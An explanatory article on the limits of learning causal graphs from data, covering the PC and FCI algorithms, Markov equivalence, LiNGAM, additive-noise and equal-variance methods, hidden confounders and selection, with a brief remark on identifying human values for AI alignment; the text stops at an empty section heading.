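# Limits of graphical causal discovery: when causal structure cannot be learned from data, and what that means for causal models of human values

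## Causal graphs and how they are learned from data

Causal discovery is the branch of statistics and computer science that tries to work out from data which variables cause which. It usually produces a causal graph, a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. Researchers use it when experiments are too expensive, too slow or impossible. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, mentions studies of protein signalling inside cells, of obsessive-compulsive and depressive symptoms in questionnaires, and of the links between currency, stock and bond markets. Much of the data is observational, meaning that nobody interfered with the system while recording it.

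The American biologist Sewall Wright was drawing causal hypotheses as diagrams by 1921. Algorithms that search for such diagrams automatically came about seventy years later, and they still face the problem that different causal graphs can generate exactly the same distribution of data, that is, the same frequencies for every combination of values. A larger sample gives a more accurate estimate of that distribution, but it doesn't help distinguish between the graphs that generate it.

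### Equations, arrows and interventions

Behind a causal graph stands a set of structural equations, one for each variable that has causes in the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame range from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the meat ranges from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done), and every other variable is 0 or 1. The graph has an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on its left. It shows which variables depend on which, but leaves out the arithmetic.

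An intervention sets a variable from outside the system. In the model, this means replacing that variable's equation with the chosen value. Suppose the knob is on high and the meat is cooking, and someone overrides the burner with kerosene and a match so that the flame is low, written do(Flame = 1). The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because the intervention has cut the arrows that led into Flame. On an untouched grill, by contrast, seeing a low flame implies that the knob is on low. Predicting the effects of an intervention requires a causal graph, because correlations only describe what can be inferred from observing a variable.

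Most systems also respond to influences that nobody measured, so the equations usually carry a noise term. Squires and Uhler (2022), in *Causal Structure Learning*, describe a family of mice. A coin flip decides whether both parents carry a genetic modification that adds 2 grams. The father otherwise weighs about 25 grams and the mother about 20, their offspring weighs the average of the two plus noise, and the offspring's own offspring weighs the same as its parent plus noise. If the noise terms are independent of one another and the arrows form no loop, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

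p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ⱼ p(xⱼ | direct causes of xⱼ)

An intervention replaces the factor of the variable it targets and leaves the other factors unchanged. It can leave arrows into that variable in place. For example, a genome edit that makes the offspring about 10 grams lighter is a "soft" intervention, because the offspring's weight still depends on its parents' weights. An edit that fixes the weight at 15 grams removes that dependence.

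Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, explain what a single arrow in a causal graph means. If the graph contains X → Y and an experimenter holds every other variable in it fixed, X and Y will vary together when she forces X to vary, but not when she forces Y to vary. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables the graph includes. If a graph has an arrow from gas level to flame, adding an intermediate step between them makes gas level an indirect cause.

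### Chains, forks and colliders

Two variables are independent if knowing the value of one does not help predict the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if the same is true among cases that share a value of the third. A causal graph implies a list of such independences, all of which follow from three small patterns.

In a chain, X → Z → Y, X and Y are correlated, but the correlation disappears when Z is held fixed. For example, heavy mice tend to have heavy grand-offspring, but among families whose middle generation weighs the same, the grandparents' weight is unrelated to the grand-offspring's weight. A fork, X ← Z → Y, produces the same pattern. If the weights of two parent mice are correlated only because both or neither have a modification that affects weight, the correlation disappears when we look only at modified couples or only at unmodified ones.

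The third pattern is the collider, X → Z ← Y. Unlike in the first two patterns, conditioning on the middle variable, here a common effect of X and Y, makes the outer two dependent. For example, knowing whether someone has pressed the igniter doesn't tell us whether the gas is on. But if the igniter is on and there is no flame, the gas must be off. Conditioning on anything further downstream of Z also makes X and Y dependent.

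In longer graphs, a set of variables blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in the set, or a collider where neither it nor anything downstream of it is in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, the graph implies that they are independent given the set. This is called d-separation. In the mouse example, two paths connect the parents, one through the modification and one through their offspring. Conditioning on the modification alone blocks both paths, but adding the offspring's weight to the set opens the second.

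Colliders make it possible to infer some causal directions from observational data. The chain, the reversed chain and the fork all imply a single independence, between X and Y given Z, so no test of independence can tell them apart. The collider implies instead that X and Y are independent without conditioning and dependent given Z, which distinguishes it from the other three.

### What the step from data to graph assumes

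Inferring arrows from independences requires assumptions. Under the Markov condition, each variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. For example, once the offspring's weight is known, its parents' weights don't help predict the next generation's.

Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, give a pair of equations that violate it. With coefficients chosen for illustration, the equations are Y = 2X + noise and Z = 3Y − 6X + noise. A one-unit increase in X raises Z by 6 through Y and lowers it by 6 directly, so X and Z are independent in the data even though X affects Z. The standard defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation requires a coincidence. Squires and Uhler note that in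 linear Gaussian models the coefficients that violate faithfulness form a set of measure zero, so randomly drawn coefficients would violate it with probability zero. Near-cancellations are less unusual, and in a small sample they look the same as exact ones. The defence also assumes that nothing has tuned the coefficients, which is doubtful for any system with a regulator, such as a thermostat designed to keep indoor temperature independent of the weather.

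Causal sufficiency means that every common cause of the measured variables is also measured. If an unmeasured variable L causes both Y and Z, an algorithm that assumes sufficiency will connect Y and Z even though neither affects the other. In *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, Zhu, Tay and Zhang (2026) acknowledge that psychologists may find this assumption hard to satisfy, but point out that regression also needs it when the aim is a causal estimate.

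The basic methods also assume that the graph has no loops and that the statistical tests give correct results. Averin and colleagues regard the assumption about tests as arguably the most fragile in practice, since the results depend on the analyst's choice of test, threshold and sample size. For data about people, causal sufficiency looks at least as fragile, because even a better test cannot supply data on a variable that nobody recorded.

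### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, introduced by Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour in 1991 and named for their first initials, is a procedure based on these assumptions. Given the Markov condition, faithfulness and causal sufficiency, an arrow connects two variables if and only if conditioning on any subset of the remaining variables leaves them dependent. Glymour and colleagues work through a four-variable example in which the true graph is X → Z ← Y and Z → W. The algorithm is given only the data and proceeds as follows.

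1. Connect every pair with a plain line. Four variables give six lines.
2. Test each pair for independence without conditioning on anything. X and Y pass, so delete the line X – Y and record that the empty set separated them.
3. Test the pairs that are still connected, conditioning on one neighbouring variable, then on two, and so on. X and W are independent given Z, and so are Y and W. That leaves X – Z, Y – Z and Z – W, which no larger conditioning set removes.
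4. Look for colliders. Take each triple A – B – C in which A and C have no line between them. If B was not in the set that separated A from C, then B is a collider. Z played no part in separating X from Y, so the algorithm draws X → Z ← Y. Z did separate X from W, so Z is not a collider on that path.
5. Propagate the arrows. The line Z – W still has no direction. An arrow from W into Z would make Z a collider between X and W, which contradicts step 4, so the arrow must be Z → W.

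In general, step 5 uses four rules that Meek published in 1995. One of the two simplest rules prevents a new collider and the other prevents a loop, as *Causal Discovery as Dialectical Aggregation* (2026) explains. The algorithm repeats the rules until no more lines gain a direction.

In this example PC recovers the true graph completely. Often it cannot, because different graphs can imply the same conditional independences. Two loop-free graphs do so exactly when they have the same lines, ignoring direction, and the same colliders among triples whose outer members are unconnected. All the graphs that match in this way form a Markov equivalence class. PC outputs a single graph representing the class, with an arrow wherever every member has that arrow and a plain line wherever members differ in direction. A plain line is therefore a correct result, since the independences do not determine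 that direction. Using the output to support a causal claim requires checking whether the claim holds in every graph of the class. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) treats this check as a separate stage of the procedure.

The procedure can also be slow, because in the worst case the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of neighbours a variable has. Glymour and colleagues say it is still feasible for tens of thousands of variables or more if the graph is sparse and the tests are fast. Errors can also spread between steps. If a test wrongly deletes a line in step 3, step 4 can produce a false collider, and step 5 then extends the mistake to neighbouring arrows.

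### Three graphs for one data set

Ni's running example shows how much can depend on a plain line. It has three variables:

X = ε₁,  Y = bX + ε₂,  W = cY + ε₃

The ε terms are independent noise with mean zero, and the graph is X → Y → W. Suppose b = 2, c = 3, and each noise term is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with variance 1. Raising X by one unit then raises Y by 2 and W by 6.

The variances of X, Y and W are then 1, 5 and 46. The covariances are 2 between X and Y, 15 between Y and W, and 6 between X and W. For Gaussian variables with mean zero, these six numbers fully determine the distribution, so there is nothing else to learn from the data. Two other graphs, with suitable coefficients, produce the same six numbers.

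| Graph | Equations, with noise variances in brackets | Change in W after raising X by 1 | Changes after raising Y by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → W | X = noise (1); Y = 2X + noise (1); W = 3Y + noise (1) | 6 | X: 0, W: 3 |
| X ← Y → W | Y = noise (5); X = 0.4Y + noise (0.2); W = 3Y + noise (1) | 0 | X: 0.4, W: 3 |
| X ← Y ← W | W = noise (46); Y = (15/46)W + noise (5/46); X = 0.4Y + noise (0.2) | 0 | X: 0.4, W: 0 |

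Under all three graphs, cases whose X is one unit higher have a W that is 6 units higher on average, so the graphs predict W from X equally well. But raising X by one unit raises W by 6 units on average under the first graph and has no effect on W under the other two. A billion more observations would make the six numbers more precise but would not help choose among the graphs. Ni writes the set of possible effects as {0, bc}, which here is {0, 6}. Given perfect tests, PC returns X – Y – W.

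An experiment on Y distinguishes the graphs because each predicts a different pair of responses, as the last column shows. Stronger assumptions, such as non-Gaussian noise, can also distinguish them.

### What "identified" means

The example contains everything in the formal definition of identification. Let 𝓜 be the class of causal models under consideration, let P(M) be the distribution of observed data that model M produces, and let τ(M) be the quantity of interest, which might be an effect, an arrow or a whole graph. If the true model is M₀, then τ is identified when

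{ τ(M) : M ∈ 𝓜 and P(M) = P(M₀) } = { τ(M₀) }

The data identify a quantity if it has the same value in every model in the class that produces the same data as the true one. In the Gaussian example, the set of values for the effect of X on W is {0, 6}, so the effect is not identified. The data do identify the equivalence class, as well as the smaller fact that X and W have no direct connection.

Whether a quantity is identified depends on the class 𝓜. Adding assumptions shrinks the class and can make an unidentified quantity identified. Enlarging the class, for example by allowing hidden common causes, can only add candidates to the collection. So a proof that a quantity is not identified still holds in every larger class, but a proof that it is identified no longer applies once any of its assumptions is dropped.

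Ni separates identification, which concerns what the full distribution of the data determines under the assumptions, from the questions of how to estimate that from a finite sample, how to compute the estimate, and how uncertain the result is given both the sample and the assumptions. Progress on one need not help with the others. Computation is an obstacle because three variables allow 25 loop-free graphs and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. NOTEARS, a method that Zheng and colleagues published in 2018, made the search easier by expressing "this graph has no loops" as a smooth equation that ordinary numerical optimisers can handle. As Ni points out, identification still depends on the statistical model. In the Gaussian example, even a perfect optimiser could not determine whether the effect is 0 or 6.

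Confusing the choice of graph with the estimation of effects does the most damage when analysts report uncertainty. An analyst who settles on the graph X → Y → W and reports an effect of 6, give or take 0.1, has measured the sampling error correctly, but the interval leaves out the chance that the effect is zero because the arrows point the other way. A larger sample will narrow the interval but will still leave out that chance.

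### Theorems, simulations and tests on real data

One kind of evidence about causal discovery is an identification theorem, which applies to every algorithm, including those not yet written. If two models in the class being considered produce the same data, no method that sees only those data can reliably choose between them. But a theorem cannot show that a particular system, such as a cell or a person, satisfies its assumptions.

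In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true graph and can therefore score an algorithm's answer against it while varying the sample size, the density of arrows or how badly an assumption is violated. But simulated data can contain clues that real data lack. In the three-variable example, the variances 1, 5 and 46 rise along the arrows, so a program that sorted variables by variance would recover the causal order, but it would fail if someone recorded W in larger units. Ni cites Reisach and colleagues (2021), who showed that such variance patterns make common simulated problems unusually favourable to some methods. Scoring should also not penalise an algorithm designed to recover only the equivalence class for leaving a line without an arrowhead when the class does not determine its direction.

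Tests on real data avoid the artificial clues, but they require knowing the true causes by other means, and that knowledge may be unreliable. Ni also advises checking how a benchmark's builders selected their cases. The most informative test on real data is to use the graph to predict the result of a new intervention, then carry out the intervention and compare. Even a clear success is evidence about that system and that kind of intervention, and it applies to another system only as far as the same assumptions hold there.

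This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people want, because some researchers propose learning people's values as a causal graph. The Alignment Forum proposal *Causal representation learning as a technique to prevent goal misgeneralization* is motivated by the hope that such a model would stay accurate in situations unlike the training data, but notes that human preferences may sometimes not be identifiable. In those cases, several causal models of a person's values would fit all the data about her but make different predictions about what she would want after an AI system changed her circumstances.

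## Theorems on passive observation with no hidden causes

The independences in observational data usually leave some arrows in a causal graph without a direction, even when an analyst has unlimited data, has measured every common cause and knows that the graph has no loops. Conditions are rarely this good, and even then, finding the remaining directions requires assumptions about how causes produce their effects.

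### Which graphs are equivalent

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, established the criterion for Markov equivalence that the PC algorithm relies on. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same adjacencies (lines, ignoring direction) and the same unshielded colliders (those whose outer variables are not adjacent). The independences determine both features, as the steps of PC illustrate. The features are sufficient for equivalence because, if two graphs share them, every unblocked path in one has a counterpart in the other.

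David Chickering showed in 1995 that reversing an arrow V → W preserves the independences if and only if V and W have the same direct causes, apart from V itself. As Squires and Uhler explain, a series of such reversals connects any two equivalent graphs. In the chain X → Y → W from the background example, the first arrow can be reversed because neither X nor Y has any other cause. The second cannot be reversed yet, because X is a direct cause of Y but not of W. Once the first arrow has become X ← Y, Y has no direct causes, so the second can be reversed too. The original chain and the two graphs produced by these reversals are the three that fitted the same six numbers.

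With only two variables there can be no collider, so a correlation between them can't show which one affects the other. Verma and Pearl derive this from Bayes' law, P(a)P(b | a) = P(b)P(a | b). Suppose 40 of 100 people exercise, and 30 of those 40 sleep well, compared with 15 of the other 60. In a model where exercise affects sleep, 40% of people exercise, and 75% of exercisers and 25% of the others sleep well. A model where sleep affects exercise produces the same data if 45% of people sleep well, and two thirds of good sleepers and 2 in 11 poor sleepers exercise. Promoting exercise would improve sleep only under the first model.

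At the other extreme, arrows may connect every pair of N variables. Such a graph has no unshielded colliders and implies no independences. Each ordering of the variables gives a different graph of this kind, with arrows running from earlier variables to later ones, so the equivalence class has N! members, which is 6 for three variables and 3,628,800 for ten. No arrow has the same direction in every member of the class.

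### How large the classes are

Most classes are much smaller than that. The 25 loop-free graphs on three variables fall into 11 classes, four of which contain a single graph (the graph with no arrows and the three colliders). Gillispie and Perlman (2001), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted the classes for up to ten variables by computer. The ratio of classes to graphs levelled off at about 0.267, or 3.7 graphs per class. About 28% of the classes on ten variables contain only one graph, but these classes account for few of the graphs. Schmid and Sly (2022), in *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes*, put the share of graphs that are alone in their class at about 7% (one in 13.65). They also proved that the expected size of a random graph's class stays below a fixed bound, however many variables there are.

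These averages give every graph equal weight, and almost all large loop-free graphs are dense, with each variable adjacent to about half the others. Dense graphs tend to have small classes because an arrow can be reversed only if the two variables it joins otherwise have the same causes, which is rare when variables have many causes. Researchers usually expect real causal graphs to be sparse. In *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) proved that for sparse random graphs, where the average number of neighbours stays fixed as variables are added, the typical class grows almost exponentially with the number of variables. They prove this by counting pairs in which one variable has no causes and is the other's only cause. If the pairs do not overlap, each arrow can be reversed independently of the others, so k pairs give at least 2ᵏ equivalent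 graphs, or more than a million for k = 20.

This theorem's constants guarantee a second such pair only in graphs with more than about two million variables, and Jahn and colleagues call for numerical studies of small graphs. The number of graphs in a class is also a poor guide to whether a particular question can be answered. The class X – Y – W has only three graphs, and X affects W in only one of them. In a class of a million graphs, the arrow a researcher needs might still point the same way in every graph.

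### Linear equations with non-Gaussian noise

To choose among equivalent graphs, the analyst has to rule out some of the ways a cause might produce its effect. Peters, Mooij and colleagues prove in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) that any distribution satisfying the Markov condition for a graph can be generated by structural equations with that graph. So with two variables, both causal directions fit any data if any equations are allowed.

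The linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM), which Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, allows only equations in which each effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. The noise terms must be independent of one another and non-Gaussian. Under these assumptions the data identify the whole graph. To see why, take two variables:

X = ε₁,  Y = bX + ε₂

Regressing Y on X gives the slope b and leaves the residual ε₂, which is independent of X. Now regress X on Y instead. If the noise variances are v₁ and v₂, the slope a and the residual R are

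a = bv₁ / (b²v₁ + v₂)

R = X − aY = (1 − ab)ε₁ − aε₂

The covariance of R with Y is b(1 − ab)v₁ − av₂, which is zero, as in any least-squares regression. But Y and R each contain both noise terms. According to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. So if either ε₁ or ε₂ is non-Gaussian, the backward residual R depends on its predictor Y, while the forward residual is independent of its predictor.

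For example, let b = 2 and let each noise term be 1 or −1 with equal probability. The backward slope is then 0.4, and there are four equally likely cases.

| ε₁ | ε₂ | X | Y | Forward residual, Y − 2X | Backward residual, X − 0.4Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 0.2 |

The forward residual is equally likely to be 1 or −1, whatever the value of X. The backward residual has zero correlation with Y, but Y determines it exactly. A method that used only correlations would not detect this difference.

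*DirectLiNGAM* (2011) turns this into an algorithm for many variables. It regresses all the other variables on each candidate in turn and looks for a candidate that is independent of all the residuals. That variable has no causes in the graph, so the algorithm puts it first in the causal order, subtracts its contribution from the rest and repeats.

An analyst can test part of the model on the same data. If the residuals are Gaussian, the method cannot determine the direction, and if no ordering leaves independent residuals, the model is wrong. But a good fit does not prove the direction. The four cases in the table also fit a mechanism in which Y takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 with equal probability and X is the sign of Y, like a switch that turns on whenever a reading is above zero. LiNGAM would then return the wrong direction, with the switch driving the reading. Only the assumption of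 linearity rules out the reverse direction, and the analyst has to justify that assumption from knowledge of the system.

Small violations do the most harm when the noise is nearly Gaussian, as it often is when many small influences add up. The dependence in the backward residual is then faint, though a large enough sample will reveal it if the rest of the model is exactly right. But a slight curve in the true relationship, an error in measuring X, or a weak hidden common cause can also make residuals dependent, possibly in both directions. *Bayesian ICA for Causal Discovery* (2026) proposes a criterion for comparing orderings that stays meaningful when the noise terms are not exactly independent. The analyst can then rank the orderings, but the identification theorem no longer guarantees that the best-ranked one is causal.

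### Nonlinear equations with additive noise

A curved relationship can reveal causal direction even if the noise is Gaussian. Suppose Y = f(X) + ε, with ε independent of X. On a plot, the points form a band around the curve with the same vertical spread everywhere. Horizontally, the band is narrow where the curve is steep and wide where it is flat. An equation for X in terms of Y would therefore usually need noise whose spread changes with Y, which would violate the assumption that the noise is independent of the cause.

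Hoyer and colleagues proved in 2009 that this asymmetry identifies the causal direction except in special cases, and Peters and colleagues extended the result to many variables. For a given curve and noise distribution, the distributions of X that permit a reverse model lie within a three-dimensional space, while the space of all distributions has infinitely many dimensions. If X and the noise are both Gaussian, a reverse model exists only when the curve is a straight line.

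In practice, the analyst fits a curve in each direction and tests whether the residuals are independent of the predictor. If both directions pass, the test does not determine which is correct. If neither passes, the additive-noise assumption may be false, but Ni points out that a badly fitted curve can also leave dependent residuals in the correct direction. If only one passes, that is evidence for that direction among additive-noise models, but the reverse could still hold with another kind of mechanism.

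How much this proves depends on how plausible additive noise is. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) calls it "a very substantive assumption" within the wider range of possible causal relations. The assumption would fail if, say, income varied more among people with more education. Whether it holds also depends on the scale of measurement, since noise that is additive for a quantity is generally not additive for its logarithm. Some extensions let the spread of the noise vary with the cause or apply a further transformation to the effect, but they require conditions of their own. If the curve is nearly straight over the observed range and the noise is nearly Gaussian, even a small departure from additivity can outweigh the asymmetry the method uses.

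### Equal noise variances

The direction of causation can be identifiable even when every equation is linear and all the noise is Gaussian. Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, proved that the data identify the graph if all the noise terms have the same variance. The variance of a variable with no causes is then just the noise variance, while every other variable has additional variance from its causes. The variable with the smallest variance must therefore have no causes.

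In the background example, X, Y and W have variances 1, 5 and 46, so X comes first. With X held fixed, the variances of Y and W fall to 1 and 10, so Y comes next. The method recovers X → Y → W and the correct effect of X on W, which is 6.

If we instead record Y in units ten times larger, its variance falls to 0.05, the smallest of the three, and the method wrongly puts Y first. Because X and W are independent given Y, the method then returns the graph X ← Y → W and estimates the effect of X on W as 0, even though the system itself has not changed.

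Here the mistake could be detected from the data, because the noise variances in the fitted model are far from equal: 5 for Y, 0.2 for X and 1 for W. In other units it could go undetected. If Y in the original data is divided by √5 and X is multiplied by √5, all three noise variances under the wrong graph X ← Y → W are exactly 1, so the check passes and the method still returns an effect of 0. For every graph in an equivalence class, some choice of units makes the noise variances equal. Passing the check therefore supports the direction only if there is an independent reason to expect equal variances in the chosen units. Peters and Bühlmann consider the assumption natural for variables from a similar domain, but standardising each variable before the analysis, a routine step elsewhere in statistics, can make it false.

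The method does not require exactly equal noise variances. With two variables and a noise-variance ratio r = v₂/v₁, the cause has the smaller variance as long as b² + r > 1. This condition still depends on units, because shrinking Y tenfold divides both b² and r by 100, which takes their sum from 5 to 0.05 in the example. *Identifiability of Gaussian Structural Equation Models with Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Error Variances* (2019) studies more general conditions for unequal variances.

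Peters and Bühlmann also tested unequal variances in simulations with ten variables and 500 observations, drawing each noise variance at random between 1 − a and 1 + a. Accuracy held up fairly well as a rose from 0 to 0.9, and was never worse than that of the PC algorithm. But variances in such simulations still tend to rise along the arrows, and there is no reason to expect this of variables recorded in unrelated units. They also compared the equal-variance model with a general Gaussian model, using a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The equal-variance model scored better in every run at a = 0.1, but in only 36% of runs at 0.3 and 7% at 0.4, so moderate inequality was usually detectable. On seven real sets of gene-activity data, the general model scored better on five. On the colon data, one of the two exceptions, the two methods returned graphs with 192 and 217 connections,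 of which only 61 matched in both position and direction.

### Feedback loops

All the theorems so far assume a graph without loops, but many systems contain feedback. Suppose X = 0.5Y + ε₁ and Y = 0.4X + ε₂, and researchers record each case only once it has settled into equilibrium. Rearranging the equations gives Y = 2X − 2ε₁ and X = 2.5Y − 2.5ε₂, which have the same solutions and so fit the same data. But raising X by one unit raises Y by 0.4 if the original equations describe the mechanism, and by 2 if the rearranged ones do. Non-Gaussian noise does not remove this ambiguity. Ni describes how the further assumption of stability removes it, where stability means that disturbances die out as they travel round the loop. A disturbance shrinks to a fifth of its size on each circuit under the original equations and grows fivefold under the rearranged ones, so only the original pair is stable.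 If loops overlap, stability may not be enough to select a single graph. When only independences are available, researchers cannot tell which way a loop runs, because Jahn and colleagues show that reversing any loop and redirecting the arrows that enter it preserves every independence. A graph with k separate loops of three or more variables therefore has at least 2ᵏ equivalents.

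## Theorems on hidden common causes and selected samples

The results so far assumed that the analyst had measured every common cause and that the variables did not affect which cases entered the data. Data about people rarely satisfy either condition. Without these conditions, a correlation has three possible explanations. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with obesity and mortality among hospital patients. Obesity might affect mortality directly, by worsening heart disease. A hidden illness might both cause weight loss and shorten life. Or the correlation might come from selection, because the sample contains only hospital patients. Obesity is associated with higher mortality in the general population, but it may be associated with lower mortality among patients, since a thin patient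 may be thin because of a serious disease.

Selection can create a correlation between unrelated variables. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people are obese, 100 have a dangerous disease and 30 have both, so the two are independent. If a hospital admits everyone with either condition, 10% of its obese patients have the disease (30 of 300), compared with all 70 of its other patients, so obesity looks protective. Admission is a collider, and anyone who analyzes only the hospital's records has already conditioned on it.

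### A hidden cause behind the chain

A hidden common cause can leave a pattern of independences intact while making the fitted coefficients wrong. Ni shows this by adding a hidden variable H to the chain X → Y → W from the background example. With the numbers used there, the equations become:

X = H + noise,  Y = bX + kH + noise,  W = 3Y + noise

X and W are still independent given Y, because every path between them passes through Y. But regressing Y on X now gives a coefficient of b + k·Var(H)/Var(X), where only b is the causal effect. Each row of this table exactly reproduces the six variances and covariances of the original example, with noise of variance 1 in the equation for W.

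| Effect of X on Y (b) | k | Variance of H | Noise variance in X | Noise variance in Y | Effect of X on W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 3/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3 |
| 0 | 9/4 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 1/2 | 0 |
| −1 | 19/6 | 18/19 | 1/19 | 1/2 | −3 |

The regression slope is 2 in every row. For any value of b, some choice of k and the variances gives the same data. The effect of X on W could therefore be any number, whereas without hidden causes it could only be 0 or 6. An analyst who sees a chain-like pattern and multiplies the slopes 2 and 3 has no grounds for treating the product as a causal effect.

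The stronger assumptions of the previous section help only partly. Under LiNGAM, H can make the residuals dependent, which may reveal that something is wrong without revealing b. Ni describes extensions that recover some of the causal relations and flag the pairs that a hidden cause may affect. Ni also describes a result for nonlinear equations that restricts how fast the functions can grow.

### The FCI algorithm

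The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI), which Peter Spirtes and colleagues developed in the 1990s, adapts PC to hidden causes and selection. It keeps the Markov condition and faithfulness but drops causal sufficiency. It outputs a partial ancestral graph, which has a mark at each end of every edge. An arrowhead means the variable at that end does not affect the variable at the other end. A tail (a plain end) means it does, perhaps through other variables. A circle means the independences do not determine whether an arrowhead or a tail is correct. If there is no selection, the common edges have the following meanings.

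| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A affects B, and B does not affect A. They may also share a hidden cause. |
| A ↔ B | Neither affects the other. They share a hidden cause. |
| A o→ B | B does not affect A. Either A affects B, or they share a hidden cause, or both. |
| A o–o B | The independences determine neither end. |

The algorithm runs in four steps.

1. Connect every pair with an o–o edge, then delete edges using the same kind of independence tests as PC.
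2. Find the colliders A – B – C by the same rule as PC, and put arrowheads at B on both edges. PC would draw complete arrows from A and C into B, but FCI leaves the marks at A and C as circles, because a hidden cause could also produce this pattern.
3. Test again with more conditioning sets. When there are hidden variables, separating two variables sometimes requires conditioning on a variable that is a neighbour of neither. FCI uses the arrowheads from step 2 to list the candidates, deletes any edges that fail the new tests, and then redoes the arrowheads.
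4. Replace circles where the existing marks force an answer. For example, suppose the edge from A has an arrowhead at B, A and C are unconnected, and B is not a collider between them. The edge B – C must then have a tail at B, so it becomes B → C.

According to Ni, the orientation rules that Jiji Zhang published in 2008 recover every mark that the independences determine. RFCI, a faster variant of FCI, runs fewer tests and loses some of this information. FCI returns X o–o Y o–o W for Ni's chain. Even the slope of 3 between Y and W can't be read as a causal effect, because the same independences would hold if Y affected X and a hidden cause affected both Y and W.

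If the data may be a selected sample, a tail at A means that A affects either the variable at the other end of the edge or whether a case enters the sample. An edge A → B therefore no longer proves that A affects B.

### What a Y-shaped pattern can certify

One more measured variable, V, can be enough to establish the effect of Y on W. Suppose V is independent of X, both are correlated with Y, and each is independent of W given Y. FCI then returns X o→ Y ←o V and Y → W, a graph shaped like the letter Y.

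The last arrow must run from Y to W, because the other explanations of their correlation can be ruled out. As in the PC example, whose graph had the same shape, W cannot affect Y, because that would make Y a collider between X and W. Nor can a hidden variable L affect both Y and W, because conditioning on Y would then open the path from X through Y and L to W, and X and W are independent given Y. Mani, Spirtes and Cooper (2012), in *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery*, show that this pattern establishes an unconfounded causal relation without assuming that there are no hidden common causes. The slope of 3 is therefore the true effect of Y on W, although the effect of X on Y is still unknown.

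The pattern also rules out sample selection that depends on Y or on anything Y affects. Such selection would condition on an effect of the collider, so X and V would be correlated in the sample. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) proves a version of this for a slightly broader pattern, allowing feedback loops and several selection variables.

This is useful, but it requires two variables that are independent of each other, both connect to the proposed cause, and have no other connection to the effect. Such pairs may be hard to find in data about people, where most traits correlate at least weakly with most others. The argument also relies on faithfulness, since a cancellation could otherwise hide a dependence between X and W.

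### Verma constraints

Graphs with hidden variables can impose constraints on the data that are not conditional independences. These include Verma constraints, also called nested Markov constraints, which are equations that hold only after reweighting the data.

Suppose a trial assigns a first drug at random. A doctor then records whether the patient has a symptom and uses only that to decide whether to prescribe a second drug, which affects recovery. The patient's unmeasured general health affects both the symptom and recovery. Does the first drug also affect recovery directly? Here are invented figures for patients who took the second drug.

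| First drug | Share of all patients with the symptom | Recovery with symptom | Recovery without symptom | Reweighted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 60% | 40% | 65% | 0.60 × 40% + 0.40 × 65% = 50% |
| Yes | 25% | 32% | 56% | 0.25 × 32% + 0.75 × 56% = 50% |

Within each symptom group, patients who took the first drug recover less often because the symptom is a collider between that drug and general health. Patients who have the symptom despite taking the drug tend to be in worse health, so the comparison is unfair and makes the drug look directly harmful. The last column averages the recovery rates, weighting each by how common its symptom group was in that arm of the trial. This average is the recovery rate we would see if everyone took the second drug, and it is the same in both rows.

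In general, write A for the first drug, B for the symptom, C for the second drug and D for recovery. If A has no direct effect on D, this sum does not depend on a:

Σ_b P(d | a, b, c) P(b | a)

A direct effect of A on D would usually make it depend on a. Independence tests cannot detect the difference, because A and D are dependent given every subset of the other variables, whether or not the direct effect exists. FCI therefore keeps an edge between them either way.

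### Inequality constraints

Other graphs limit the data without imposing any equation. Suppose an employment agency sends randomly chosen people a letter inviting them to a training course. The letter affects attendance, attendance affects whether they find work, and unmeasured motivation affects both attendance and employment. This graph, known as the instrumental scenario, implies no independences among the three measured variables and no Verma constraint, but it still rules out some data.

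Imagine that 60% of people without a letter skip the course and stay unemployed, while 60% of people with a letter skip the course and find work. Random assignment makes the two groups alike. So if the letter affects employment only through attendance, then if everyone skipped the course, at least 60% of people would be unemployed and at least 60% would be employed. These shares add up to 120%, so the letter must affect employment in some other way. Judea Pearl's instrumental inequality generalises this argument.

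An inequality provides evidence against a graph only when the data violate it. If the two shares were 40% and 30%, the letter could still have a separate effect on employment. But inequalities can distinguish graphs that imply the same equations. *Deriving Complete Constraints in Hidden Variable Models* (2026) gives two graphs on four binary variables that imply the same independence and no other non-trivial equations. One graph imposes 16 inequalities, which only require probabilities to be non-negative. The other imposes 24, eight of which restrict the data further.

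### How much independences miss

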